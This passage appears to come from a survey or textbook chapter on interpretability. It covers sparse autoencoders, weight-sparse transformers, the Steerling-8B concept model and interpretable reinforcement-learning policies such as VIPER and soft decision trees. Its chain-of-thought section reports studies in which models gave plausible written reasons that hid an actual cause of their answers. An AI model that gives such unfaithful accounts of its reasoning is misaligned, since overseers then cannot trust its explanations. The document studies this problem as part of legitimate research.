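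*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained autoencoders with versions in which a main component stayed at its random starting values. If training discovers the network's real features, the random versions should do much worse. On a test of detecting properties of a text from five features, the random versions trailed by only 3 to 8 percent. When the network ran on the autoencoder's approximations of its activations, freezing the directions at random values made its predictions only modestly worse. A version whose directions could move slightly from their random starting points matched or sometimes beat the fully trained autoencoders.

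Random directions can score nearly as well as trained features on these tests, much as Adebayo and colleagues found that some saliency maps hardly changed when they replaced a network's weights with noise. This is mainly a problem with the tests, because it makes their scores poor evidence that the directions mean anything. Some trained features may still be real, but showing that requires an experiment on the particular feature, such as changing it and checking a predicted effect on the output.

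Features that a sparse autoencoder extracts from one trained network can also become part of another network's computation. The CoCoMix method trains a new language model to predict these features as well as the next word, and mixes the predicted features into the model's internal representations.

### Weight-sparse transformers

Researchers at OpenAI took another approach to overlapping features. They trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, while forcing most of the weights to be zero. Each neuron then has few connections, which limits how many unrelated computations it can take part in.

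The constraint makes the network easier to understand, but people still can't read it like a small decision tree. They first have to extract a circuit, the part of the network that performs one task, such as closing a string in a computer program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. They do this by removing parts until only those the task needs are left, and then they work out what each remaining part does.

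The designers constrained the model so that they could understand it, and the circuit is part of the model's real computation. But researchers extract the explanation after training, and it covers only one narrow task. Gao and colleagues classify these networks as intrinsically interpretable, and extracting the circuits is a post-hoc method by Molnar's definition. Both labels are correct, and a reader needs both to know what the researchers did.

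Gao and colleagues report that networks with sparse weights are less capable, run inefficiently on current hardware and are hard to scale up. One response is to train a sparse network and an ordinary one together, with linear maps between their representations, and use features found in the sparse network to annotate the ordinary one. The sparse network then serves as a post-hoc explanation of the ordinary network.

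### Chain of thought

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. The model produces each word from the text so far, including this reasoning, so changing the reasoning can change the answer. But the input also includes the original question, and the model can reach its answer through internal steps that never appear in the text.

Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models multiple-choice questions after worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models tended to pick A as well, and gave plausible reasons that did not mention the pattern, although it was one of the causes of their answers.

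Madsen and colleagues trace the problem to training. Models learn to explain themselves from explanations that people wrote or approved, but people cannot see how models compute their answers, so training rewards convincing explanations whether or not they are faithful. A faithful explanation is still possible in principle, because the same weights produce both the answer and the explanation.

Søgaard points out that "post-hoc" can mean after training or after the model has produced its answer. A chain of thought is post-hoc only in the first sense, because the model writes it before answering. If a user asks for reasons after the model has answered, the explanation is post-hoc in both senses, and the answer cannot have depended on it.

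### Steerling-8B and its five conditions

The company Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, in February 2026. The release post, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), calls it the first inherently interpretable language model. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, who built it, define inherent interpretability by five conditions that training must bring about:

1. Nativeness: the variables in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output.
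2. Agreement: the explanation predicts how the output score will change when someone alters those variables or the input.
3. Validity: training has prepared the model for such alterations.
4. Interpretation: the description of each variable accurately tells people what it encodes.
5. Coverage: the variables account for at least a stated share of the output, and the explanation reports the remainder.

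Agreement has a numerical form. If $\Delta\ell_y$ is the actual change in the score of output $y$ and $\hat{\Delta}\ell_y$ is the change that the explanation predicts, then for some stated tolerance $\xi$

$$|\Delta\ell_y - \hat{\Delta}\ell_y| \le \xi$$

This is close to checking a predicted change by making it. The validity condition addresses the objection that erasure tests give the model text with parts erased, which is unlike anything it has seen. Concept leakage violates the interpretation condition, but the conditions of nativeness, agreement and validity can still hold, as with the applicant's 4.5 points for a steady job.

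The definition always refers to a particular kind of explanation, so a model may be inherently interpretable only with respect to its concepts. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues say they do not claim that people can understand the whole model or every neuron in it.

### Splitting each score into concepts

Steerling-8B writes in blocks of 64 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It starts each block as a row of blanks and fills them in step by step. For each position, a transformer computes a list of numbers $h$. An ordinary language model would turn $h$ directly into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Steerling first splits it:

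$$h = \underbrace{\sum_i k_i K_i}_{\text{known concepts}} + \underbrace{\sum_j u_j U_j}_{\text{unknown concepts}} + \ \varepsilon$$

Each $k_i$ is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly concept $i$ is present, and $K_i$ is the direction that represents it. There are about 33,000 known concepts, which the researchers named before training, and about 100,000 unknown ones, which the model forms for itself. The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever the concepts leave over. Because the final step from $h$ to the scores is linear, the score of each token $y$ splits in the same way:

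$$\ell_y = \sum_i k_i\,(K_i \cdot w_y) + \sum_j u_j\,(U_j \cdot w_y) + \varepsilon \cdot w_y$$

Here $w_y$ is the list of weights for token $y$, and the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. For example, a token's score of 8 might be made up of 3 points from known concepts, 4 from unknown concepts and 1 from the residual.

The split is exact only because $\varepsilon$ is defined as the remainder. The equation would hold even if the concepts explained nothing and $\varepsilon$ equaled $h$. The quality of the explanation therefore depends on how small $\varepsilon$ is and how accurately the concepts are named.

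To keep the residual small, the researchers penalised the model for leaving information in it and randomly switched the residual off during training. They measured success by the share of a score's total magnitude that comes from concepts, which would be 7/8 in the example. For the real model, this share averaged 87.6 percent, and 89.3 percent after further training to follow instructions. It includes the unknown concepts, so it doesn't measure how much of the output goes through concepts that people named in advance, which would be only 3/8 in the example.

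Guide Labs reported that removing the residual from the trained model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. But in trials with smaller models, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues found that training without a residual reduced capability enough that they decided to keep it.

### Whether the names are right

No existing list of concepts was large enough, so the researchers made one. A language model tagged 44 million short passages, and the researchers grouped its 14 million different tags into the 33,000 concepts. Another model then labelled the training text with these concepts. To test the concept names, the researchers showed people the words most typical of a concept and asked them to rate how well various names fitted those words, without telling them where the names came from. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people and 2.72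 for names of similar but wrong concepts.

This shows that the names suit the labelled text. To test whether they also suit the trained model's variables, a language model rated how well each concept's name matched the tokens whose scores the concept raises most. The ratings averaged 3.77 out of 5. Neither test would show if a "sports" concept also encoded gender.

To limit leakage, the researchers gave the final step the true concept labels early in training instead of the model's own estimates, as in the remedy for concept bottlenecks. They gradually phased this out by the end of the second stage of training, because no labels are available when people use the model. After that, the model could again benefit from putting extra information into its concept scores. A measure of overlap between the known and unknown concepts, for which lower is better, rose from 1.5 to 2.9 during instruction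 training.

Another test is to strengthen a concept and see whether the text changes accordingly. After the first stage of training this often failed, and about a third of the concepts never became active however much the researchers strengthened them. The model had not been exposed to such interventions, so the condition of validity did not hold. The researchers then trained it to respond to them. On a scale from 0 to 2, the score for the presence of the chosen concept rose from 1.07 to 1.25, and the score for text quality rose from 0.97 to 1.06. The combined score was 1.15, about the same as for the earlier version when the researchers named the concept in the prompt instead.

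Few people outside the company have published assessments. In a comment on the forum LessWrong headed *Steerling-8B*, simulus responded to the release post by suggesting that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable without the concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. The design partly addresses this concern, since the concepts enter every score directly and changing one changes the output. But the concern is still reasonable for the transformer that determines which concepts are active. It holds about 96 percent of the parameters and nobody can interpret it, so it may activate "sports" for reasons that have little to do with sport.

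### Three explanations with different standing

Steerling-8B also offers explanations in terms of the input and the training data, and these answer the three questions differently from the concepts.

Integrated gradients can be used to score the words of a prompt, with a blank token as the baseline. The method is post-hoc, but training prepared the model for it, because the model was trained on many texts with blanks and learned to treat a blank as missing information. This makes the blank a better baseline than an arbitrary one. However, the method also evaluates the model at points partway between the blank and the actual word, and no training text contained such mixtures. Replacing the word with a blank and running the model again would avoid these mixtures.

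Steerling retrieves training passages that resemble its output. A separate model produced the index of passages, and a small additional network translates Steerling's representations into that index. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues say that this measures similarity and do not claim that the retrieved passages caused the output. This is explanation by example, a post-hoc method, although Steerling's makers call the model inherently interpretable.

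### What the concepts cost

To test whether interpretability worsens predictions more as models grow, the researchers trained pairs of small models, one with the concept module and one without, over a thousandfold range of computing power. Some pairs were diffusion models like Steerling, which fill in blanks, and the others were ordinary models that predict one token after another. In the ordinary models, ten times more computing power lowered the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by about 13 percent without the module and 15 percent with it. In the diffusion models, the figures were about 11 and 15 percent.

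The models with concepts thus improved faster, but partly because they started at a disadvantage. The list of concepts is the same size for every model, so the concept module made up about 89 percent of the smallest models' parameters and only 4 percent of Steerling's. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues acknowledge this, and conclude only that the module worsens performance by a small amount that stays fixed as models grow. The experiment supports that conclusion within the range they tested.

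They also found that larger models detected concepts better, sent more of each score through those concepts and had concept directions that matched their names better. A curve fitted to the small models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, and the actual loss was 2.72. Small trials were a worse guide to other choices. One schedule for how many tokens to blank out did slightly better in the trials, but in the full run it worsened performance on a test of general knowledge and made the known and unknown concepts overlap more. A second stage of training largely fixed both problems.

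At full size, the available comparison is with other organisations' models, which had 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The table gives average benchmark scores in percent, with a different set of benchmarks for each column.

| Model | Before instruction training | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
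| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Before instruction training, Steerling beats the two weakest models and is roughly 10 percent below the average of its peers. Afterwards it is more than 18 points behind each of the three strongest. These figures don't show how much of the gap is due to the concepts, because Steerling also had less computing power and its builders say they gave it too little mathematics and code. Measuring the concepts' effect at this size would require a second model of the same size, trained on the same text without the concept module.

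### Alternatives to both kinds

In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen and colleagues argue that both intrinsic and post-hoc researchers have taken faithfulness for granted. Designers of intrinsic models tend to make one part readable and treat it as an explanation of the whole model, as they did with attention. Post-hoc researchers keep proposing methods that others later discredit. For example, many papers used probes to argue that language models learn grammar, until others found that probes did equally well on untrained networks.

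They propose training the model so that explanations of it become faithful or at least testable, without restricting its architecture, and describe three ways to do this.

One approach is to train a model together with a method that explains it. For example, a selector might choose a few words from each application letter, and a predictor would then decide using only those words. Even so, the selected words may not reveal the real reasons for the decision. If the selector keeps the first word of every letter it classifies for refusal and the last word of every letter it classifies for approval, the predictor can learn this code and ignore what the words mean. The selector has then made the decision itself, and the selected words don't explain it. Training the two separately prevents the code, though the selector may still fail on letters unlike those in its training data.

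Another approach that fits neither kind is the one already described, in which RoBERTa and GPT-2 learned to handle incomplete inputs. One difficulty is finding the explanation that scores best on the erasure test, because each word is either kept or removed, so there is no gradient to guide the search.

The last is to have models explain themselves in words. Madsen and colleagues consider this potentially dangerous, because the explanation comes from a black box and they know of no way to make it faithful. Even measuring its faithfulness is hard.

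How these proposals are classified depends on the criterion used. RoBERTa trained on incomplete inputs is constrained so that people can explain it, but the explanation is not part of the model's computation and is produced after training. In 2024, Madsen and colleagues presented this approach as an alternative to both intrinsic and post-hoc interpretability. The 2026 paper on Steerling, which Madsen co-wrote, calls such a model inherently interpretable with respect to explanations of its input.

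Defenders of intrinsic models can reply that the criticism applies much less to models that people can read in full than to networks with one readable part. A bank doesn't need to assume that its two-question tree is faithful to the model, because the tree is the model. Madsen and colleagues partly concede this, accepting linear regression as intrinsically interpretable. They would praise a company for choosing it, provided the company still measures faithfulness. The criticism has had some effect for larger models, as the five conditions for Steerling show. Gao and colleagues warn that intrinsic explanations may look plausible and still misrepresent a model's reasoning, and suggest testing them with post-hoc tools.

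The best reply from the post-hoc side is that some methods no longer rely on plausibility. Researchers can change a component inside a network and measure the effect on the output. Gao and colleagues agree that this gives stronger evidence of local faithfulness, but they find the results too fine-grained to combine into an explanation of the whole model. A more practical reply is that most companies use general-purpose models they did not train, and alternatives that depend on special training cannot explain a model that someone else has already trained.

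## Agents with readable, converted and explained policies

Milani and colleagues point out that many methods for explaining an agent's policy borrow from supervised learning by treating the state as the input and the action as the label. Researchers can then train a readable policy, convert a trained network into one, or leave the network unchanged and explain its choices.

*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) includes a readable policy for Mountain Car. The policy computes a score for each action from the car's position $p$ and velocity $v$, and takes the action with the highest score.

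| Action | Score |
|---|---|
| Reverse thrust | $0.969p - 30.830v + 0.575$ |
| No thrust | $-0.205p + 22.592v - 0.630$ |
| Forward thrust | $-0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054$ |

Near the bottom of the valley, where $p$ is about −0.5, the policy selects reverse thrust if the car is rolling backwards at more than about 0.009 per step, and forward thrust at almost any other speed. The policy pushes the car in the direction it is already moving, so the car swings higher each time until it gets over the hill.

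### Soft trees

Reinforcement learning usually improves a policy by many small adjustments, each in the direction that increases expected reward. This doesn't work on an ordinary decision tree, because moving a threshold slightly leaves the action unchanged in most states and switches it in a few. Fitting a tree once with CART doesn't work either, because there is no fixed dataset of correct actions and the agent keeps reaching new states as it improves.

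Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, make the questions soft. Each question sends a share $\mu$ of the decision down one branch and the rest down the other:

$$\mu(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(\beta\cdot x-\phi)}}$$

Here $x$ is the list of the state's features, $\beta$ holds a weight for each feature, $\phi$ is the threshold, and $\alpha$ sets how sharp the split is. Suppose $\mu$ is 0.7 and the two leaves choose forward thrust with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2. The tree then chooses forward thrust with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. A small change in any weight changes this probability only slightly, so the usual training methods work.

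Silva and colleagues recommend adjusting the policy directly rather than learning Q-values. In a problem with four states, where the best threshold is 2.5, the direct method's updates fell to zero at only one threshold, about 2.465. With Q-learning, they fell to zero at five thresholds, only one of which was right.

A soft tree is hard to read because each question mixes all the features and every leaf contributes to every decision. After training, Silva and colleagues convert it into an ordinary tree by keeping only the feature with the largest weight in each question and only the most probable action in each leaf. The table shows average rewards, where higher is better.

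| Task | Soft tree | Same kind of tree made hard | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 500 | 499.5 | 500 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 97.9 | −88.0 | 87.7 |
| Tracking wildfires with drones | −32.0 | −36.4 | −86.7 |
| Small battles in StarCraft II | 6.6 | 4.2 | 6.6 |

On the landing task, the conversion turned a policy slightly better than the network into one that was far worse. The conversion may have discarded useful information. If a question weights the spacecraft's tilt at 0.6 and its sideways speed at 0.5, the hard version tests only the tilt, although the speed mattered almost as much.

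Silva and colleagues asked 15 participants to predict a policy's action in five states of the pole-balancing task. Participants were faster with a hard tree or a rule list than with a network, and rated both as more usable, even though the researchers had simplified the network's weights to make the arithmetic manageable. However, training had optimised a different policy from the one people could read.

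### Asking questions as actions

Topin, Milani and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Bounding MDPs*, avoid this conversion by making the tree's questions part of the task. Their method, CUSTARD, gives the agent extra actions that ask about the state. The agent chooses its actions without seeing the state itself, and knows only a lower and an upper bound for each feature. In Mountain Car, with position and velocity rescaled to run from 0 to 1, one decision might go like this:

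1. The agent starts with bounds of 0 and 1 on both features.
2. It asks whether the velocity is at most 0.5. The answer is yes, so the upper bound on velocity falls to 0.5.
3. It chooses reverse thrust. The car moves, and all the bounds return to 0 and 1.

A small penalty for each question discourages useless ones. A neural network can choose all these actions, and the policy is still exactly a decision tree, because the network's only inputs are the bounds. To write out the tree, an analyst starts from the widest bounds, looks up the network's action, and follows both answers to every question until the network chooses a real action. The analyst can then discard the network.

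This method can find the best tree of a given depth, which often differs from a cut-down version of the best large tree. Topin and colleagues demonstrate this with a road 50 units long. One lane has no potholes but gives 10 percent less reward per unit. Each pothole in the other two lanes subtracts 5 points, and a tree needs many tests of position to avoid them all. When limited to a shallow tree, CUSTARD used the safe lane, which gives 45 points over the whole road. VIPER, which converts a trained expert into a tree, was still trained to imitate the expert's weaving and scored lower. With no limit on depth, the best version of CUSTARD averaged 49.2 points and VIPER 46.3. Topin and colleagues designed the road to bring out this difference, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about other tasks.

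The extra actions also make learning harder. *Optimal Interpretability-Performance Trade-off of Classification Trees with Black-Box Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested CUSTARD on simple classification problems. A version that kept an exact table of Q-values found the best tree every time, but a version that estimated them with a neural network found it in only some runs.

### Converting a network with VIPER

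The obvious way to convert a network, called behaviour cloning, is to record its actions while it controls the agent and fit a tree to the records, as one would with the bank's network. When Silva and colleagues tried this on the pole-balancing task, the tree scored 66 out of 500. The records contain only states that the network reaches, so the tree does not learn how to recover from its own mistakes.

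VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, lets the tree make those mistakes during training:

1. Run the network and record each state with the network's action.
2. Draw a sample from the records, favouring states where a wrong action is costly, and fit a tree to it with CART.
3. Let the tree control the agent, and record the action that the network would have taken in each state the tree reaches.
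4. Add these records to the earlier ones and return to step 2.
5. After a set number of rounds, test all the trees and keep the best.

Steps 1, 3 and 4 come from an earlier algorithm called DAgger. Bastani and colleagues added the weighting in step 2, which gives each state the weight

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

where $V(s)$ is the future reward if the network keeps control and the second term is the Q-value of the worst action. Suppose that in one state of Mountain Car, the network's choice has a Q-value of −40 and the worst action has −55. The weight is 15. In another state the values are −30 and −31, so the weight is 1, and a record of the first state is 15 times as likely to enter the sample. A small tree cannot copy everything the network does, and the weights direct it to the decisions that matter most.

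This made the trees much smaller. For the Atari game Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes (questions and leaves together) that won every point, while DAgger needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. The tree took the positions and movements of the ball and paddle as inputs, although the network it imitated used the pixels on the screen. On a simulated running robot called half-cheetah, a tree with 9,757 nodes earned a reward of 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189.

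A tree of this size, like the bank's tree with 10,000 leaves, can be read only one path at a time. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes this objection to VIPER's larger trees. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) adds that VIPER's trees, though smaller than DAgger's, are still larger than necessary. But Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly so that a computer could check them. In Pong, they measured how far a state could change before the chosen action changed. This took under three seconds per state for the tree. For a comparable network, four of the five states took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes, and the fifth was unfinished after an hour.

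### Saliency maps for Atari agents

An engineer who wants to keep the network can ask which parts of the screen affect its choices. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blur a small patch of the frame and measure the change in the network's scores for the actions:

$$S(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I) - \pi_u(I_{ij}) \rVert^2$$

Here $I$ is the original frame, $I_{ij}$ is the frame with a blur around pixel $(i,j)$, and $\pi_u$ is the list of scores. The method uses blurring because covering a patch with a grey square would add edges. Repeating this across the frame gives a saliency map, and doing so for every frame gives a video.

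The maps worked well in a test where the researchers knew the answer. They trained some agents on frames with extra pixels that encoded an expert's next move, and others on frames where those pixels were random. The two groups appeared to play equally well, but the maps clearly showed which agents depended on the extra pixels. In Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, 35.5 percent of 31 students identified the agent with the more robust strategy before seeing the maps, and 58.1 percent did afterwards.

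Researchers usually draw larger conclusions from such maps. For example, when strong Breakout agents open a gap in the bricks and send the ball through it, the map often highlights the gap, and researchers may conclude that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence for a total of 46 claims about agents' behaviour. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

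Atrey and colleagues then tested three such stories by changing the state of the game itself, so that the agent still saw a normal screen:

- **Tunnels in Breakout.** If the agent has learned to recognise tunnels, moving the bricks sideways should move the bright area with the tunnel. The brightness instead depended heavily on where the tunnel was.
- **The score in Amidar.** In this maze game, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's own figure. Changing the displayed score made the agent play worse, by different amounts for different changes, while the maps hardly changed.
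- **Enemies in Amidar.** Enemies seemed to light up when they came close, which suggested that the agent had learned to watch for them. Measurements showed no substantial relation between distance and brightness, and moving the enemies made almost no difference.

The maps can still be useful despite these results. The Amidar map correctly showed that the score mattered, which few people would have guessed, but it could not show how the agent used the score. The Breakout test measured the map's brightness, not where the ball went, so the agent may still aim at some tunnels. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to suggest hypotheses, which researchers should then test by experiment.

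*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) raises a further problem with explaining agents that choose by Q-values. A Q-value reflects both how good the state is and how good the action is. If blurring a patch lowers the Q-value of forward thrust from −40 to −50 and that of reverse thrust from −55 to −65, the patch will look important, even though forward thrust is still better by 15 and the agent's choice doesn't change.

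Practitioners report mixed experiences with tools that explain agents. In *Decisions that Explain Themselves*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2022) interviewed ten people who use such tools at work. One had used a saliency map to discover that a StarCraft agent depended on irrelevant background, and fixed the problem by changing the algorithm. Another had converted a network into a tree and found the tree's explanations trivial for simple behaviour and plainly wrong for sophisticated behaviour.

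### Why agreement at each step misleads

Fidelity measures how often the surrogate agrees with the network on single outputs, which is what matters to a loan applicant. For an agent, people often want to know what will happen over a whole run. If the surrogate agrees with the network with probability $q$ at each step, independently of the other steps, it agrees at all $T$ steps with probability $q^T$.

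| Agreement per step | Whole run of 50 steps | Whole run of 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8% | 0.004% |
| 99% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 82% |

Real errors are not independent, so if a converted policy agrees with the original on 95 percent of single steps, anywhere from 0 to 95 percent of whole runs could match. A run of 50 steps would contain 2.5 disagreements on average. If every run has two or three, no run matches completely, but if all the disagreements fall in one run out of twenty, the other 19 do. An analyst therefore has to measure agreement on whole runs directly.

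The calculation also assumes that the surrogate encounters only states where it is 95 percent reliable. This holds if the network controls the agent and the surrogate is only used to explain each decision. If the surrogate controls the agent, or if someone uses it to predict a long run, one wrong action leads to a state that the network might never have reached. A surrogate trained by behaviour cloning has no examples from such states, so its next action is more likely to be wrong.

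In the worst case, one mistake loses all later rewards, as when the pole falls off the cart. Suppose a run has $T$ steps, each worth one point and each with a small chance $\varepsilon$ of a mistake. A mistake at the start loses $T$ points and a mistake at the end loses one, so the expected loss is about $\varepsilon T^2/2$. Doubling the length of the run roughly quadruples this loss. If each mistake lost only one point, the expected loss would be $\varepsilon T$ and would only double.

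Bastani and colleagues give an example in which the policy that agrees more often with the expert earns less reward. In one version, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor. A side passage near the left end leads to a reward of 60, and the right end has a reward of just under 60. The expert walks left and turns into the passage. A policy that always goes left takes the expert's action in 19 of the 20 states it visits, but misses the turning and earns nothing. A policy that always goes right agrees with the expert in only one of its 20 states, but earns almost the full reward.

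High agreement can thus hide a disastrous error, and low agreement may be harmless. Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, have financial trading in mind, where on most days it hardly matters whether the agent buys an asset and on a few days nearly all the profit is at stake. Their method fits a simple policy, such as a linear one, to recorded runs of an expert. It rewards the simple policy for resembling the expert and also for choosing actions with high expected returns. They prove a lower bound on how much worse the simple policy can be:

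$$J(\pi_I) - J(\pi_E) \ \ge\ \mathbb{A} - \frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)^3}\,\lVert \pi_I - \pi_E \rVert_\infty^2$$

$J$ is a policy's expected total reward, $\pi_I$ and $\pi_E$ are the simple policy and the expert, and $\mathbb{A}$ is the average advantage of the simple policy's actions in the states that the expert visits. The norm is the largest difference between the two policies in any state. The bound explains why the method has two goals, but it is too loose to guarantee much. With $\gamma$ at 0.99 and rewards of at most 1 per step, no policy can earn more than 100, but if two deterministic policies disagree in even one state, the norm is 2 and the last term is almost two million.

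### Direct training compared with conversion

Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, use "information loss" for the gap between the policy that training optimises and the tree that people read. Their method, SYMPOL, keeps the tree hard throughout training, which means that it rounds the answer to each question in the tree to yes or no before the agent acts. It leaves out the rounding only when calculating the next adjustment to the tree. A neural network estimates future rewards during training but never chooses an action, so people can read the same tree that earned the reward.

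Such training is unstable because changing the question at the top of the tree can redirect most states to different leaves. Marton and colleagues reduce this instability by collecting more experience between adjustments as the agent improves. Their trees average about 50 nodes, compared with the roughly 1,000 they cite for VIPER. SYMPOL did about as well as neural networks in most of their environments, and better where the features were categories. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) reports that SYMPOL was consistently among the best readable policies and earned much higher rewards than other tree methods in several environments, including the landing task on which the converted soft tree did so poorly.

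Other direct methods have a smaller advantage, or none. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) improves ordinary trees step by step without imitating a neural network, and describes the results as competitive with VIPER's. One of the tree methods beat the neural networks in 4 of the paper's 17 environments.

Kohler and colleagues studied conversion on a much larger scale. They turned expert networks into about 40,000 small policies: linear policies, decision trees, trees whose tests combine several features, and small networks. Letting the student control the agent during training, as DAgger and VIPER do, clearly beat behaviour cloning on control tasks and simulated robots. The converted policies almost always matched the expert on classic control tasks such as Mountain Car, but on average they did not on simulated robots and Atari games. Small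 networks tended to score highest on the control tasks, and trees on the Atari games.

Kohler and colleagues compared the readability of policies without running a study for each one, by measuring how long a policy takes to choose an action and how many bytes it occupies. These measurements correspond, respectively, to Lipton's two versions of simulatability, following one decision and reading the whole model. They first rewrote every policy as plain step-by-step arithmetic, because otherwise policies of the same type but very different sizes got nearly the same measurements. This method ranks policies with little effort, but it ignores whether the features mean anything to a reader.

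Conversion therefore seems adequate for simple tasks, or when a computer will check the tree and it can be large. If people have to read the tree, there is a good case for training it under a size limit from the start, since an expert trained without that limit may rely on a strategy that no small tree can carry out.

For harder tasks, researchers often make only part of the agent readable. In *SkillTree* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024), a decision tree chooses among learned skills for a robot arm, and a neural network carries out each skill for several steps. The researchers first train a soft tree and then convert it by imitation, because simply keeping the most heavily weighted feature at each node often makes a tree much worse. *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) instead uses a network to process the input and a decision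 tree to choose the action. In a skiing game, the network extracts features from the picture, such as the positions of the next gate and the nearest tree. If the network misplaces the gate, the decision tree may steer the skier into it, and the reason it gives will be readable but based on the wrong position.

### When the tree replaces the network

Milani and colleagues classify VIPER as a method that converts a policy after training, and note that its tree explains an approximation of the original policy, not the policy itself. This is true while the network controls the agent, but Bastani and colleagues intended the tree to replace the network. Once it does, the tree is the policy, and the network's only role was in training it. The tree then meets the criterion that Gao and colleagues propose for intrinsic methods, because changing one of its decision rules changes what the agent does.

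Bastani and colleagues used VIPER to produce a tree with 31 nodes for a simplified version of Pong, and it never lost in 50 test games. A program that searches for counterexamples then found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. The original network did not make this mistake, so the tree was wrong as an explanation of the network in that situation. It could still be repaired as a policy, which the researchers did by adding a question at the top. The program then proved that the repaired tree never loses. The proof does not cover the network, which may have undiscovered faults of its own.

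An engineer who uses the tree to explain the network needs to measure fidelity, which is how often the two agree in the states the network visits. If the tree replaces the network, the engineer can ignore fidelity, but should measure the tree's reward and look for dangerous actions in the states the tree reaches. For half-cheetah, replacing the network would reduce the reward by about 4 percent.

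A tree that replaces the network is the agent's actual policy, so it no longer has to be faithful to the network. A large tree is still not readable, though, and the half-cheetah tree has about 4,900 questions in it.

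## Why the division fits sequential decision-making poorly

Research on agents has taken over the division into intrinsic and post-hoc interpretability from supervised learning, along with four assumptions:

- Training produces one function, which is what people need to understand.
- Explaining single outputs is enough.
- People who can read the model know how it will behave.
- Every method belongs either to the design of the model or to the time after training.

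These assumptions suit a loan model fairly well, but each of them causes difficulties with agents.

### An agent has several parts

Once a bank has trained its model, the model is the only thing to interpret. An agent may also have a value function, which estimates future rewards, and a model of its environment, which predicts the state that will follow each action. Explaining the agent's behavior may also require knowing its reward and what happened during training.

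Some of these parts can be readable when others are not. Suppose a delivery robot considers every sequence of three moves and takes the first move of the sequence that ends closest to the customer. This rule is easy to understand, but it relies on a neural network to predict where each move will lead. If the network wrongly predicts that the robot can pass through a glass door, the robot will drive into the door, and reading the rule will not reveal why.

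In *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Glanois, Weng and colleagues (2021) therefore consider an agent's inputs, its models of the environment and the reward, and its decision-making separately. They see little point in applying Lipton's kinds of transparency to an agent as a whole. A simulatable agent would need simple inputs, a simple reward and simple decisions all at once, which is hard to achieve in practice. The terms are more informative when applied to single parts. One approach in their survey combines uninterpretable inputs with a simulatable reward and policy. The skiing agent is a similar mixture, in which a network locates the gates and a decision tree steers.

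Even a policy that people can read in full may not contain the reason for a behaviour. The three formulas for Mountain Car do not show that the agent loses a point at every step. If it lost points only for using fuel, its best policy would be never to push.

Training can matter as much as the reward. In *Unveiling the Black Box*, Goel, Moore and colleagues (2025) study agents that simulate cyberattacks and object that most methods explain only the finished policy. An agent may settle on a narrow tactic early in training, and neither its final policy nor its total reward will show how that happened.

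Understanding a supervised model can also require knowing its history. Doctors could read the asthma term in the pneumonia model, but they had to know about intensive care to understand where the term came from. For some purposes the policy is enough, as when an inspector wants to know what VIPER's tree will do in a given state. People can also apply the division to one part at a time, calling the delivery robot's rule intrinsically interpretable and its predictions a black box, but then they can't describe the whole robot with one label.

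### Questions about plans

A refused applicant asks about one decision, while a passenger whose car moves into the left lane may want to know where the car is going. A saliency map might correctly show that the network responded to the empty lane, but the passenger would still not know that the car will turn left in a kilometre.

Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, make this objection to methods that explain a single decision by its input features. Their alternative groups states into abstract states and estimates how likely the agent is to move from each group to the others. For the delivery robot, the result might look like this:

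| From | To | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying a parcel | Parcel delivered | 80% |
| Carrying a parcel | Battery low | 20% |
| Battery low | Charging | 100% |
| Charging | Carrying a parcel | 100% |

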